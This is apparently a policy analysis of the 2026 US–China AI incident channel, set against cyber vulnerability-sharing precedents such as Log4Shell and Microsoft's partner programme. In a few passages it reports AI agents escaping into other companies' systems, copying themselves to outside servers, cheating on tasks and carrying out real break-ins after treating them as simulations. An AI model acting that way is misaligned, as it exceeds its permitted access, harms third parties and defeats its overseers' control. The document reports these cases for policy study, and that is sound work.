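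But the people closest to the talks write as though no such arrangement existed. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Karson Elmgren, lists notification procedures among the things the two governments still have to set up. Elmgren was one of the three Americans on the April trip. Xiao's article from early September 2026 says that an OpenAI agent "reportedly" escaped into Hugging Face's systems, which suggests that even Xiao, a leading figure in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, was relying on public accounts. Xiao wanted the two governments to have a way to tell each other about major incidents and unexpected behaviour by frontier models, and thought a practical first step was for agencies on each side to name an emergency contact. Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel later that month.

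## What have the American and Chinese governments agreed?

The American and Chinese governments have held official talks on AI since 2024, but their agreement on incidents is recent and very short. Each government's account of the September 2026 summit describes the incident channel in a single sentence.

### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials first met on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's envoy for emerging technology, led the Americans. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a team from several ministries. The Americans raised the risks of advanced models and China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their technology sector. The two sides issued separate accounts and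 held no second round under President Biden. The difference in who led each side matters for incident sharing because a diplomat who covers North America can protest against an export rule, but would have to ask someone else whether a fault in an American model could also exist in a Chinese one.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi made a statement on human control of nuclear weapons. It is a promise about each country's own conduct and doesn't require either government to tell the other anything.

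Presidents Trump and Xi revived the official talks during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement gave no date, agenda or lead agency. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, notes that the leaders discussed AI guardrails in Beijing but signed nothing. According to a more hopeful analysis from Fudan University, the meeting moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. The governments returned to the subject four months later.

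### The September agreement

On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Xinhua reported only that the two sides had discussed issues relating to AI. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Beijing had still not said by the next day whether it accepted the proposal.

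The delegations were better matched than in Geneva, since both consisted of economic officials, but neither was led by an AI specialist. China's commerce ministry then announced that the two countries had held their "first" AI dialogue, apparently treating it as the start of a new series.

The presidents met at the White House on 24 September. That morning Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Xi, standing next to him hours later, said that AI development must always remain under human control. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published one in a fact sheet, and China's State Council published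 its version on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Its task | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
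| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the two sentences about the channel probably mean the same thing. The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text does not use it. The wording matters when somebody has to decide whether an event qualifies, because many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official who wants to avoid reporting a failure in an ordinary model could point to that narrower meaning.

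Bessent had proposed a notification mechanism for incidents with national security consequences, but the final texts describe a communication channel for incidents of any kind. This change is less conspicuous but may matter more. The channel covers more incidents, but the commitment looks weaker, because a notification mechanism implies that each government must tell the other about an incident, while a channel only gives them a way to do so. The texts are short, so the difference could also be due to loose drafting.

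### What the texts leave open

Neither text defines an incident. The Hugging Face break-in crossed company boundaries and involved a dangerous ability, but it is debatable whether it threatened American national security, let alone China's. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, says the main unsettled issue is who decides what counts as an incident. It says Beijing insists on reciprocity and does not want Washington to set the threshold alone. But if each government judges its own incidents, either could withhold an embarrassing one without breaking the agreement.

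The texts do not name an office in either country to send or receive reports. Bessent has led for the Americans, but the Treasury does not test frontier models, and Huxiu found no Chinese body that had publicly taken on the role. The texts also set no deadline. Under California's 15-day reporting limit, even a government that passed on every report immediately could be doing so more than two weeks after the incident.

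It is just as unclear what a government should do after receiving a warning. It might have to reply or keep the warning secret, or it might be free to share it with its own developers. Developers are the most likely to need the warning, and keeping it within government would do little to help a laboratory with the same fault.

Yuyuantantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, raised similar questions in early October. Its article, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, says the governments must settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and how to deal with a side that fails to report. The last item goes well beyond the September texts. Stanciuc writes that Bessent presented the mechanism as a means of communication, not as anything like a treaty, so an American negotiator would probably resist penalties. The account does not state an official negotiating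 position, but it cites people involved in the Chinese side of the talks, and Beijing tolerates its commentary on such matters.

Military AI incidents may go through a separate channel. At the same summit, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an AI system in a weapon or an intelligence office failed, officials would first have to decide which channel to use. Nothing published so far connects the two channels.

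### Is the channel operating?

The American and Chinese governments have probably not yet agreed to share information about AI incidents. In late September, Huxiu described such sharing as still a concept. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuantantian that time had been very short and the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account so far, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents. A report of the same speech by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话*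 (2026), quotes him less definitively, as saying that Washington and Beijing were setting up the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted a week later that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes the meeting as warm despite disputes over chips.

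The next day Bessent announced a more specific agreement on CNBC, that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not start major military action by itself. By Bessent's account, this extends the 2024 principle beyond nuclear weapons. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how it would work. Like the 2024 commitment, it is a rule about each country's own conduct. Bessent called it one of the trip's major achievements. A working incident channel would have been an obvious achievement to mention too, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on the interview, does not mention one.

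The November session of the dialogue is also hard to trace. On 24 November it was still described as due that month in a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). It may have taken place at the Shenzhen summit, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue, but no results from a separate meeting of officials appear to have been published. By early December neither government had publicly said that the channel was open, though officials could have privately exchanged names and telephone numbers, which would be enough for a first message.

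Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in mid-December. They will also need to discuss tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, so they will have less time for AI.

### Why each government moved

American officials worried about what AI agents could do to computer systems. According to Stanciuc, Nikkei reported shortly after the summer's test break-ins, and before the September talks, that Washington intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information on threats. Bessent gave a broader reason in New York, saying that the world's two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency".

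The form of the agreement also suited Trump, because an incident channel doesn't slow down any American laboratory. He had resisted calls to slow AI development on the grounds that China would catch up, and two days before the White House meeting he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. American developers also wanted something like the incident channel. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the UN Security Council on 23 September for fast, shared incident reporting.

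A more dramatic explanation circulates in China. In spring 2026, according to a CNN report that Huxiu relays, American military analysts used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot generated a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the chatbot's report and found it baseless. If the account is right, this was the kind of near miss a channel should cover, and China had a strong interest in learning the truth about it.

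A Huxiu article presents the near miss as the direct cause of the agreement, because CNN published its story on 18 September, the talks began on the 20th and the texts appeared on the 26th. That timing is weak evidence, since the presidents had already agreed on a dialogue in May and neither government has connected the episode with the talks. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. The near miss may have influenced American officials who already knew about it, but nobody has shown that it did.

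Beijing seems to be motivated by both worry about the technology and concern for its own standing. According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could together prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The essay cannot have caused the September agreement, which came first, but a party journal would be unlikely to print such a warning if the leadership thought the danger imaginary. Only weeks before the summit, however, the leadership and state-backed media had at first dismissed warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews.

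In the talks, China also appears as one of two leading AI powers with a shared responsibility, which is how its foreign ministry described the relationship in May. But the talks have not brought looser chip controls, which were among Xi's main requests. Greer kept them off the agenda in New York, and on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again to cover foreign data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Beijing still went ahead with the summit, as it had gone ahead in September after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models' abilities by training on their outputs. So far, both governments have kept AI risk separate from the dispute over chips, but it is uncertain whether they would manage that during a serious incident.

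### What is the dialogue for?

American specialists disagree about how much the talks should attempt. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander would confine them to technical exchange. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, favours having each government deal with its own developers in parallel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, emphasises crisis management with red lines. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, focuses on limits on capability.

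Technical exchange requires the least from either government, and Bessent's speech in November partly fits this category. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Officials could use such an exchange to discuss an old incident, with the victims' names removed and the fault already fixed, but it would give them no reason to call each other about a new one.

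By acting in parallel, the two governments could each learn more about their own laboratories and so have more to share. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, thinks they should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Washington and Beijing could each impose such duties without agreeing on enforcement. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuantantian that if federal cooperation is slow, California could try things first and build trust. Most of the leading American developers are based there, but a state could hardly run an emergency line to Beijing.

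The incident channel fits best under crisis management. Red lines would help define when to use it, because a government could report, for example, that an AI agent had copied itself to outside servers without proving that national security was at stake. The presidents' statements on nuclear weapons and military decisions already resemble red lines, although they come with no procedure. Experience with older hotlines suggests that a call might go unanswered.

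Limits on AI capability would need far more trust, and each government would have to check what the other's laboratories were training. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Trump's public position in September excluded new limits, and no details of the guardrails mentioned in Shenzhen have been published.

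The American and Chinese governments have begun with an alert system, but the order of steps is disputed. At the Security Council, Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's promises, and after that set up a global alert system. Starting with alerts is defensible because a warning can be useful even between governments that have agreed on nothing else, and an alert system takes little effort to try. But without verification, a government that receives a warning has to judge it by its opinion of the sender.

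Beijing may also want a wider membership than Washington does. Yuyuantantian calls for more countries to have a voice, and George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told ABC News that other countries might follow the example if a risk notification mechanism were set up. For now the agreement covers only China and the United States. Russia and the states outside both blocs are not part of it.

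The American side has not settled on one purpose either. On 10 November, Bessent spoke of a direct line for serious incidents. Ten days later, he defended the American lead in AI as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A discovery like that is among the first things one might expect an incident channel to carry, but Bessent announced it on television as an argument for staying ahead of China.

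## Why does cyber incident information rarely cross US–China lines?

Computer security is the closest precedent for the AI incident channel. American and Chinese organisations run much of the same software, so each side would gain from hearing about faults the other finds, and in 2015 their presidents agreed on a cyber hotline. Yet the two governments tell each other very little, largely because it is risky to share information about a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. Until the maker repairs the flaw, a description that shows a defender what to fix also shows an attacker how to get in.

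Suppose an American agency discovers a flaw that lets it break into mail server software used by offices in both countries. If it tells the software's maker, the maker will release an update and the agency will lose its access to Chinese servers. If it warns only Beijing, it will lose that access and also give Chinese hackers a way into every unpatched American server. If it tells no one, it avoids both problems but leaves American servers open to anyone else who finds the flaw.

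Keeping software flaws secret can be harmful. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used a flaw in Windows for years without telling Microsoft, until someone stole the agency's tool and published it in April 2017. The next month, hackers used it in the WannaCry ransomware attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

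Flaws also lose their value quickly. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites a figure of nine days between report and repair in 2018–19. A government that wants to hack others therefore needs a steady supply of new flaws. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) treats flaws unknown to the maker, or "zero-days", as a strategic resource and examines whether the United States can obtain enough to compete with China.

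### How each government decides

American agencies submit the security flaws they find to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Intelligence, defence and civilian departments then weigh the value of using a flaw against the risk of leaving it open, considering how widely the product is used and how likely a rival is to find the same flaw. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosure the default unless there is an overriding interest in using the flaw. Disclosure means telling the maker or the public, so Chinese users get the fix when the update arrives, but Beijing gets no separate warning.

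Little is known about the results. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence, reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Ten of them were flaws from earlier years that officials had reconsidered, so the government had presumably kept some of those for a year or more. The appendix omits the number of flaws the agencies kept, so outsiders can't tell whether agencies usually disclose the flaws they find. According to Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, loopholes also let agencies withhold some flaws from review. Daniel's *After the Flood* (2026) argues that AI will soon find so many flaws that the process will have to change.

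China relies on compulsory reporting. In July 2021, the industry ministry, the CAC and the police ministry issued rules on vulnerabilities that took effect that September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) sets out the duties. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. If the flaw is in another company's component, it must also tell the supplier. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it unless the ministries agree. During a "major national event", they also need police approval to publish. They may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's provider. A company that refuses to correct a violation of the rules can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000).

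Commentators disagree about who has to report. Schneier (2021) wrote in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government. In Duan and Xie's account, the two-day deadline applies only to providers, and the rules encourage unconnected individuals to report but don't require it. The difference matters less than it seems, because a researcher who tells the provider about a flaw starts the provider's two-day deadline. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still listed the rules among China's current cybersecurity laws.

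The exception for the provider lets a researcher in Hangzhou warn an American software company about a flaw in its own product, which the company can then repair. The researcher would break the rules by also telling the US government or an American hospital that runs the software, even if the flaw puts them at risk.

### Log4Shell

Three months after the rules took effect, they were tested when an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found one of the worst software flaws ever discovered. The flaw was in Log4j, a free program that keeps records of what other software does, which developers had built into thousands of products. An attacker could take over a machine by getting it to record a specially written message. The flaw, later nicknamed Log4Shell, received the maximum severity score of 10. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by an American panel of officials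 and company experts, reconstructs most of what followed.

| Date (2021) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 November | The Alibaba engineer emails the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit behind Log4j, with a working demonstration |
| 26 November | The two-day deadline for telling the ministry passes, if it applied |
| 29 November | Apache's volunteers start work on a repair, in public view |
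| 9 December | A Chinese security firm posts about the flaw on WeChat, and the Alibaba engineer alerts Apache |
| 10 December | Apache releases its first repair, earlier than planned; three more updates follow by the end of the month |
| 13 December | Alibaba tells the ministry, according to the Chinese government |
| 22 December | Chinese media report that the ministry has penalised Alibaba Cloud |

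The engineer's email of 9 December was a timely warning from one bloc to the other, and Apache acted on it. Apache learned from the email that the flaw was no longer secret, saw reports on Twitter of attacks, and released its first fix the next day. Hackers also moved quickly, and five days after the flaw became public, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it.

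The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud as a partner in sharing threat information for six months, according to the South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug*. *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch*, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says the ministry first heard of the flaw on 9 December, from another organisation. The South China Morning Post notes that companies in the industry normally tell the software's maker first, while the new law encourages them to tell the government first.

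Alibaba may not have broken the law. The board reads the two-day rule as covering Alibaba's own products that contained Log4j, not Log4j itself. Telling Apache was legal, and it was probably a duty for a company whose products used Log4j. A lawyer could therefore argue that the ministry punished Alibaba for failing to file a report, not for warning Americans. But the next engineer who finds such a flaw will remember that a colleague's warning to Apache got the company into trouble, and the board feared that this would discourage similar warnings.

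Chinese officials later gave a different impression. The board sent the Chinese government questions about the case, and an attaché from the embassy in Washington replied orally on 7 July 2022, four days before the board's report came out. The attaché said that Alibaba's discovery and its report to the software's provider were "worthy of recognition", but didn't mention a penalty and would not answer further questions. The board could not confirm why the ministry had acted.

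If Alibaba had met the deadline, the ministry would have known about Log4Shell two weeks before the repair. The head start would have been smaller in practice, since anyone watching Apache's public discussions could have noticed the flaw from 29 November. The board reviewed classified material and found no sign that Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean hackers had exploited the flaw before 9 December. That is reassuring about Log4Shell but is little evidence of whether the rules lead to misuse, because the ministry apparently didn't have the information.

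### Where the ministry's reports go

American suspicion of the two-day rule stems from where companies' reports go. Cary and Del Rosso traced the reports' path using Chinese regulations, membership lists and archived web pages. The industry ministry must share the reports in its database with the police ministry and with CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team. CNCERT gives partner organisations access to its own database. These partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and Beijing Topsec, a Chinese military contractor that investigators have linked to the theft of data from the American insurer Anthem.

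The Ministry of State Security also receives flaws more directly. It runs a separate database, which 151 Chinese security companies had signed up to support by 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculate that these companies must provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones. They based these minimums on the membership requirements (a top-tier company must submit 35 a year), not on a count of flaws delivered. Leaked files from the Chinese contractor i-Soon point to another source. According to Insurance Journal (2025), employees discussed a request to the police ministry for zero-days found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. Until the police ministry stopped them from travelling in 2017, Chinese researchers won large prizes at foreign contests, where the makers of the affected products learned of the flaws.

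There is good evidence that Chinese intelligence can see the reports, but weaker evidence that it uses them in attacks. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), written for Congress, states that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. The best support for this claim predates the new rules. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates and found that the ministry's database had probably delayed publishing serious flaws while its hackers used them. Microsoft said in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and that the rules were a "likely" cause, but it had less than a year of data. *China* (2024), by the French security firm Intrinsec, treats the measured effect of the rules as limited.

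The industry ministry also has an innocent use for the reports, which is to help Chinese companies repair their products, many of which badly need it. Cary and Del Rosso doubt that this justifies collecting every report before a repair exists, since a government can do little for defenders in nine days. A Chinese official could answer that American intelligence agencies also study unpublished flaws before deciding what to do with them, but China's system reaches further. In an interview with The Record, Cary compared it to ordering every American company to report to CISA, the US civilian cyber agency, and then inviting the NSA and the CIA to join in. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to report flaws quickly, but only those that attackers are already exploiting.

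### Microsoft closes a door

The two-day rule raised the question for American companies of whether warning a Chinese partner in effect meant warning Chinese intelligence. Microsoft answered it in 2025 for its Active Protections Program, which gives security companies around the world details of flaws shortly before the fix is released, so that their products can block attacks from the first day. About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the program.

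In May 2025 a researcher at a hacking contest demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. Microsoft warned its partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. The first known attacks also came on 7 July. Microsoft's fix that month was incomplete, and hackers compromised dozens of companies and government agencies. Microsoft blamed two groups working for the Chinese state and a third, based in China, that used the flaw to spread ransomware.

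Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked the details, and that July it restricted its Chinese partners, as Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported in August. The timing fits a leak but doesn't prove one, since skilled hackers could have found the flaw themselves once they knew somebody had broken into SharePoint at a contest. *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, notes that Microsoft had already expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech, from the program for leaking in 2012.

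The new restriction covers partners in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", so even a Chinese company with a clean record loses access because of a law it cannot change. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* reports that instead of sample code demonstrating the flaw, these partners now receive a general written description at the same time as the fix.

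That is a real loss for defenders in China. Attackers study each patch to work out what it fixes, and the Cyber Safety Review Board cites a 2022 case in which this took them less than 48 hours. Chinese security companies now start writing protections only when attackers start studying the patch. Their customers include hospitals and factories that run Microsoft's software and have nothing to do with espionage. Beijing wanted its rule to provide early knowledge of flaws, but one result is that Chinese companies get less of that knowledge from abroad.

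### The 2015 agreement

Governments could in principle avoid this problem by sharing what they know about attacks and criminals, but not about unrepaired flaws. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping tried this in September 2015. Their agreement is best known for a promise that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. The rest of the text, which the White House published on 25 September, was about sharing information. Each country would respond promptly when the other asked for information or help with malicious cyber activity. Both would investigate cybercrime, collect electronic evidence and tell each other the results. Ministers would meet twice a year to review the speed and quality of each side's responses, and a hotline would handle requests that ran into trouble.

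The 2015 terms were much more precise than those Trump and Xi agreed on for AI eleven years later. The text named the US secretary of homeland security and the attorney general as co-chairs and listed the Chinese ministries that would take part, including the Ministry of State Security. It also set a deadline for the first meeting and specified the hotline's purpose.

Officials used much of the agreement at first. Ministers met in December 2015 and in June and December 2016, agreed on guidelines for requests and held a joint exercise. The two sides even discussed a very sensitive incident, the theft of more than 20 million people's personal records from the US Office of Personnel Management. The United States had discovered the theft earlier in 2015, and American officials suspected the Chinese state. After the December 2015 meeting, Xinhua reported that China had investigated and found the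 theft to be an ordinary crime. Chinese police had reportedly made arrests. Few people in Washington believed this explanation, and there was no way to check it. The two sides had exchanged information as the agreement intended, but they had not resolved who was responsible.

The US and Chinese governments worked out procedures for the hotline in 2016, but there seems to be no public account of anyone using it in an emergency.

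The promise about trade secrets probably did some good for a while. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported a steep fall in break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, a year before the agreement, and FireEye also credited a reorganisation of China's military and American indictments of Chinese officers.

Neither government ever cancelled the 2015 agreement. The first Trump administration moved its work into a new dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, and the two governments reaffirmed their 2015 promises at the first meeting, in October 2017. The dialogue does not appear to have met again. In November 2018 a senior NSA official said that China was breaking its promise on trade secrets, and the next month the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking companies on behalf of the Ministry of State Security. By then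 tariffs dominated the relationship, and neither government had much to gain from reviewing how promptly the other responded to its requests for information.

### When an incident becomes a charge

Since then the two governments have mostly discussed cyber incidents through public accusations. In May 2023 the United States and its closest allies described a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon. In early 2024 American agencies added that the group had hidden inside the networks of water, energy and transport companies, apparently so it could disrupt them in a war. Later that year the US government disclosed that another group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telephone companies. In August 2025 agencies from 13 countries published a long technical notice about that campaign and named three Chinese companies as accomplices.

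Much of that notice was ordinary defensive advice, such as which flaws in network equipment the hackers had exploited and how to find traces of the hackers. A Chinese telephone company with the same equipment could have used this advice. But the notice was also an accusation, like Anthropic's report on the misuse of Claude Code, so Beijing was unlikely to pass it on.

China's own notices have the same problem. In 2024 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published a series of reports calling Volt Typhoon an American invention. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people as NSA agents and accused them of attacks on the Asian Winter Games. That October the Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had broken into China's national timekeeping centre, starting in 2022 through a flaw in the messaging service of a foreign brand of phone. If that is true, millions of people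 might want to know which brand, but the ministry didn't name it, so its accusation was useless as a warning.

Organisations that repair the damage from cyberattacks have also become involved in attribution, or naming who carried them out. In December 2024 CNCERT, the natural Chinese contact for a foreign response team, publicly accused American intelligence of attacking two Chinese technology organisations. An American engineer who called CNCERT about a break-in would now have to wonder whether the details might appear in its next accusation. A Chinese engineer could reasonably have the same worry about calling CISA, which signs the American notices.

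Officials have said more in private. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a closed meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials linked the Volt Typhoon intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as an indirect admission. The remarks were useful to hear, but they were closer to a threat than a warning and didn't help anyone find the hackers.

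### What still crosses

Software fixes pass freely between the US and China. When Apache released its update for Log4j, China's industry ministry used it to warn Chinese organisations within a week. A fix is the safest kind of warning because it reaches everyone at once and makes the flaw less useful to attackers.

Chinese researchers still report flaws to foreign makers, as the 2021 rules allow. An earlier Atlantic Council study, which Cary and Del Rosso cite, found that China was a significant source of flaw reports to makers worldwide. It also found that reports from some Chinese companies fell sharply after the US government put those companies on a trade blacklist, so the Chinese rules are not the only obstacle. At least one foreign manufacturer told Cary and Del Rosso that it has received far fewer reports from China since the rules took effect. The company was reporting its own flaws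 to the ministry's database, as the law requires, but received no information from it about flaws that others had found in its products.

Contact between national response teams is harder to measure. According to a Chinese government paper, CNCERT has arrangements with 31 foreign teams to handle incidents jointly, but the list is not public and it is unclear whether CISA is on it. When Cary and Del Rosso asked about the arrangements, CNCERT referred them to its press releases. Some contact does cross blocs. The Chinese team signed a cooperation agreement in 2011 with the teams of Japan and South Korea, both American allies, and the three held regular meetings for years afterwards.

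Formal questions sometimes get an answer too. When the Cyber Safety Review Board wrote to Beijing about Log4j, the reply was short and late, but it included a date that the board had from no other source. The United States gave up that route in January 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon.

### AI failures that are not vulnerabilities

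Many AI incidents reveal nothing a rival could use as a weapon. If an agent misreads a sensor and shuts off a town's water, a description of the mistake will help other water companies but be of little use to a hacker. Intelligence agencies would have little reason to keep it secret. The same is true of OpenAI's finding that its agents tended to cheat on tasks they could not solve.

Other findings look harmless but could help an attacker. Claude went ahead with real break-ins partly because it treated its surroundings as a simulation. A developer needs to know this to train the fault away, but a criminal could exploit it by telling a model that its target is only an exercise. Such faults may also take longer to fix than software flaws. Apache's volunteers wrote their first fix for Log4j in about a week, although they had to follow it with others. A developer may need weeks to retrain a model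 and cannot recall copies of an open-weight one. When reporting these faults, the sender could describe the behaviour and how to test for it, but leave out the wording that triggers it.

China's rule about telling only the provider would also work differently for AI. When ordinary software has a flaw, the foreign maker usually needs the warning. An AI developer normally finds the fault in its own model, and competitors with similar models need to hear about it. It is unclear whether the 2021 rules treat a model's bad behaviour as a vulnerability. If they do, a Chinese laboratory could tell Anthropic about a fault in Claude but not about the same fault in its own model.

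Blame should be less of a problem for accidents, since nobody ordered them. The exception is an AI agent that breaks into someone else's systems, as several did in the summer of 2026. If an American agent did this to a company in Shenzhen, the company's records would show an intrusion from American servers, and CNCERT already publicly attributes such intrusions to American intelligence. A message from Washington within hours might prevent that accusation, but Washington would have to admit that an American laboratory was responsible before China asked.

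Officials stopped meeting under the 2015 agreement because US–China relations had deteriorated and nobody needed the meetings enough to defend them, not because of the kind of information involved. An AI channel could end for the same reasons, even if it only ever carried news of harmless mistakes.

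## Who is told when AI finds a flaw in software that everyone uses?

Log4Shell was a single flaw, but in 2026 AI models began finding serious flaws by the thousand. American models found most of the known ones, so a few American companies and agencies had to decide whom to tell about flaws in software used worldwide.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found flaws in all the major browsers and operating systems. The company did not release it to the public because it feared that attackers would misuse it. It set up a programme called Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access so they could check their own software. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux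 Foundation among the first partners.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices, and built a working attack that could have let a criminal run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. Most of these figures come from Anthropic and its partners. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

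In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, to join the first 50 or so in Project Glasswing. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) gives the total as 150, apparently counting only the June group. None of the members was Chinese. Most of the newcomers provide critical infrastructure, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on a typical one could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). An attack on one of China's largest banks or telephone companies could easily affect that many. Anthropic said it wanted to expand to many more places, but named only "US and allied governments" as partners in planning the expansion.

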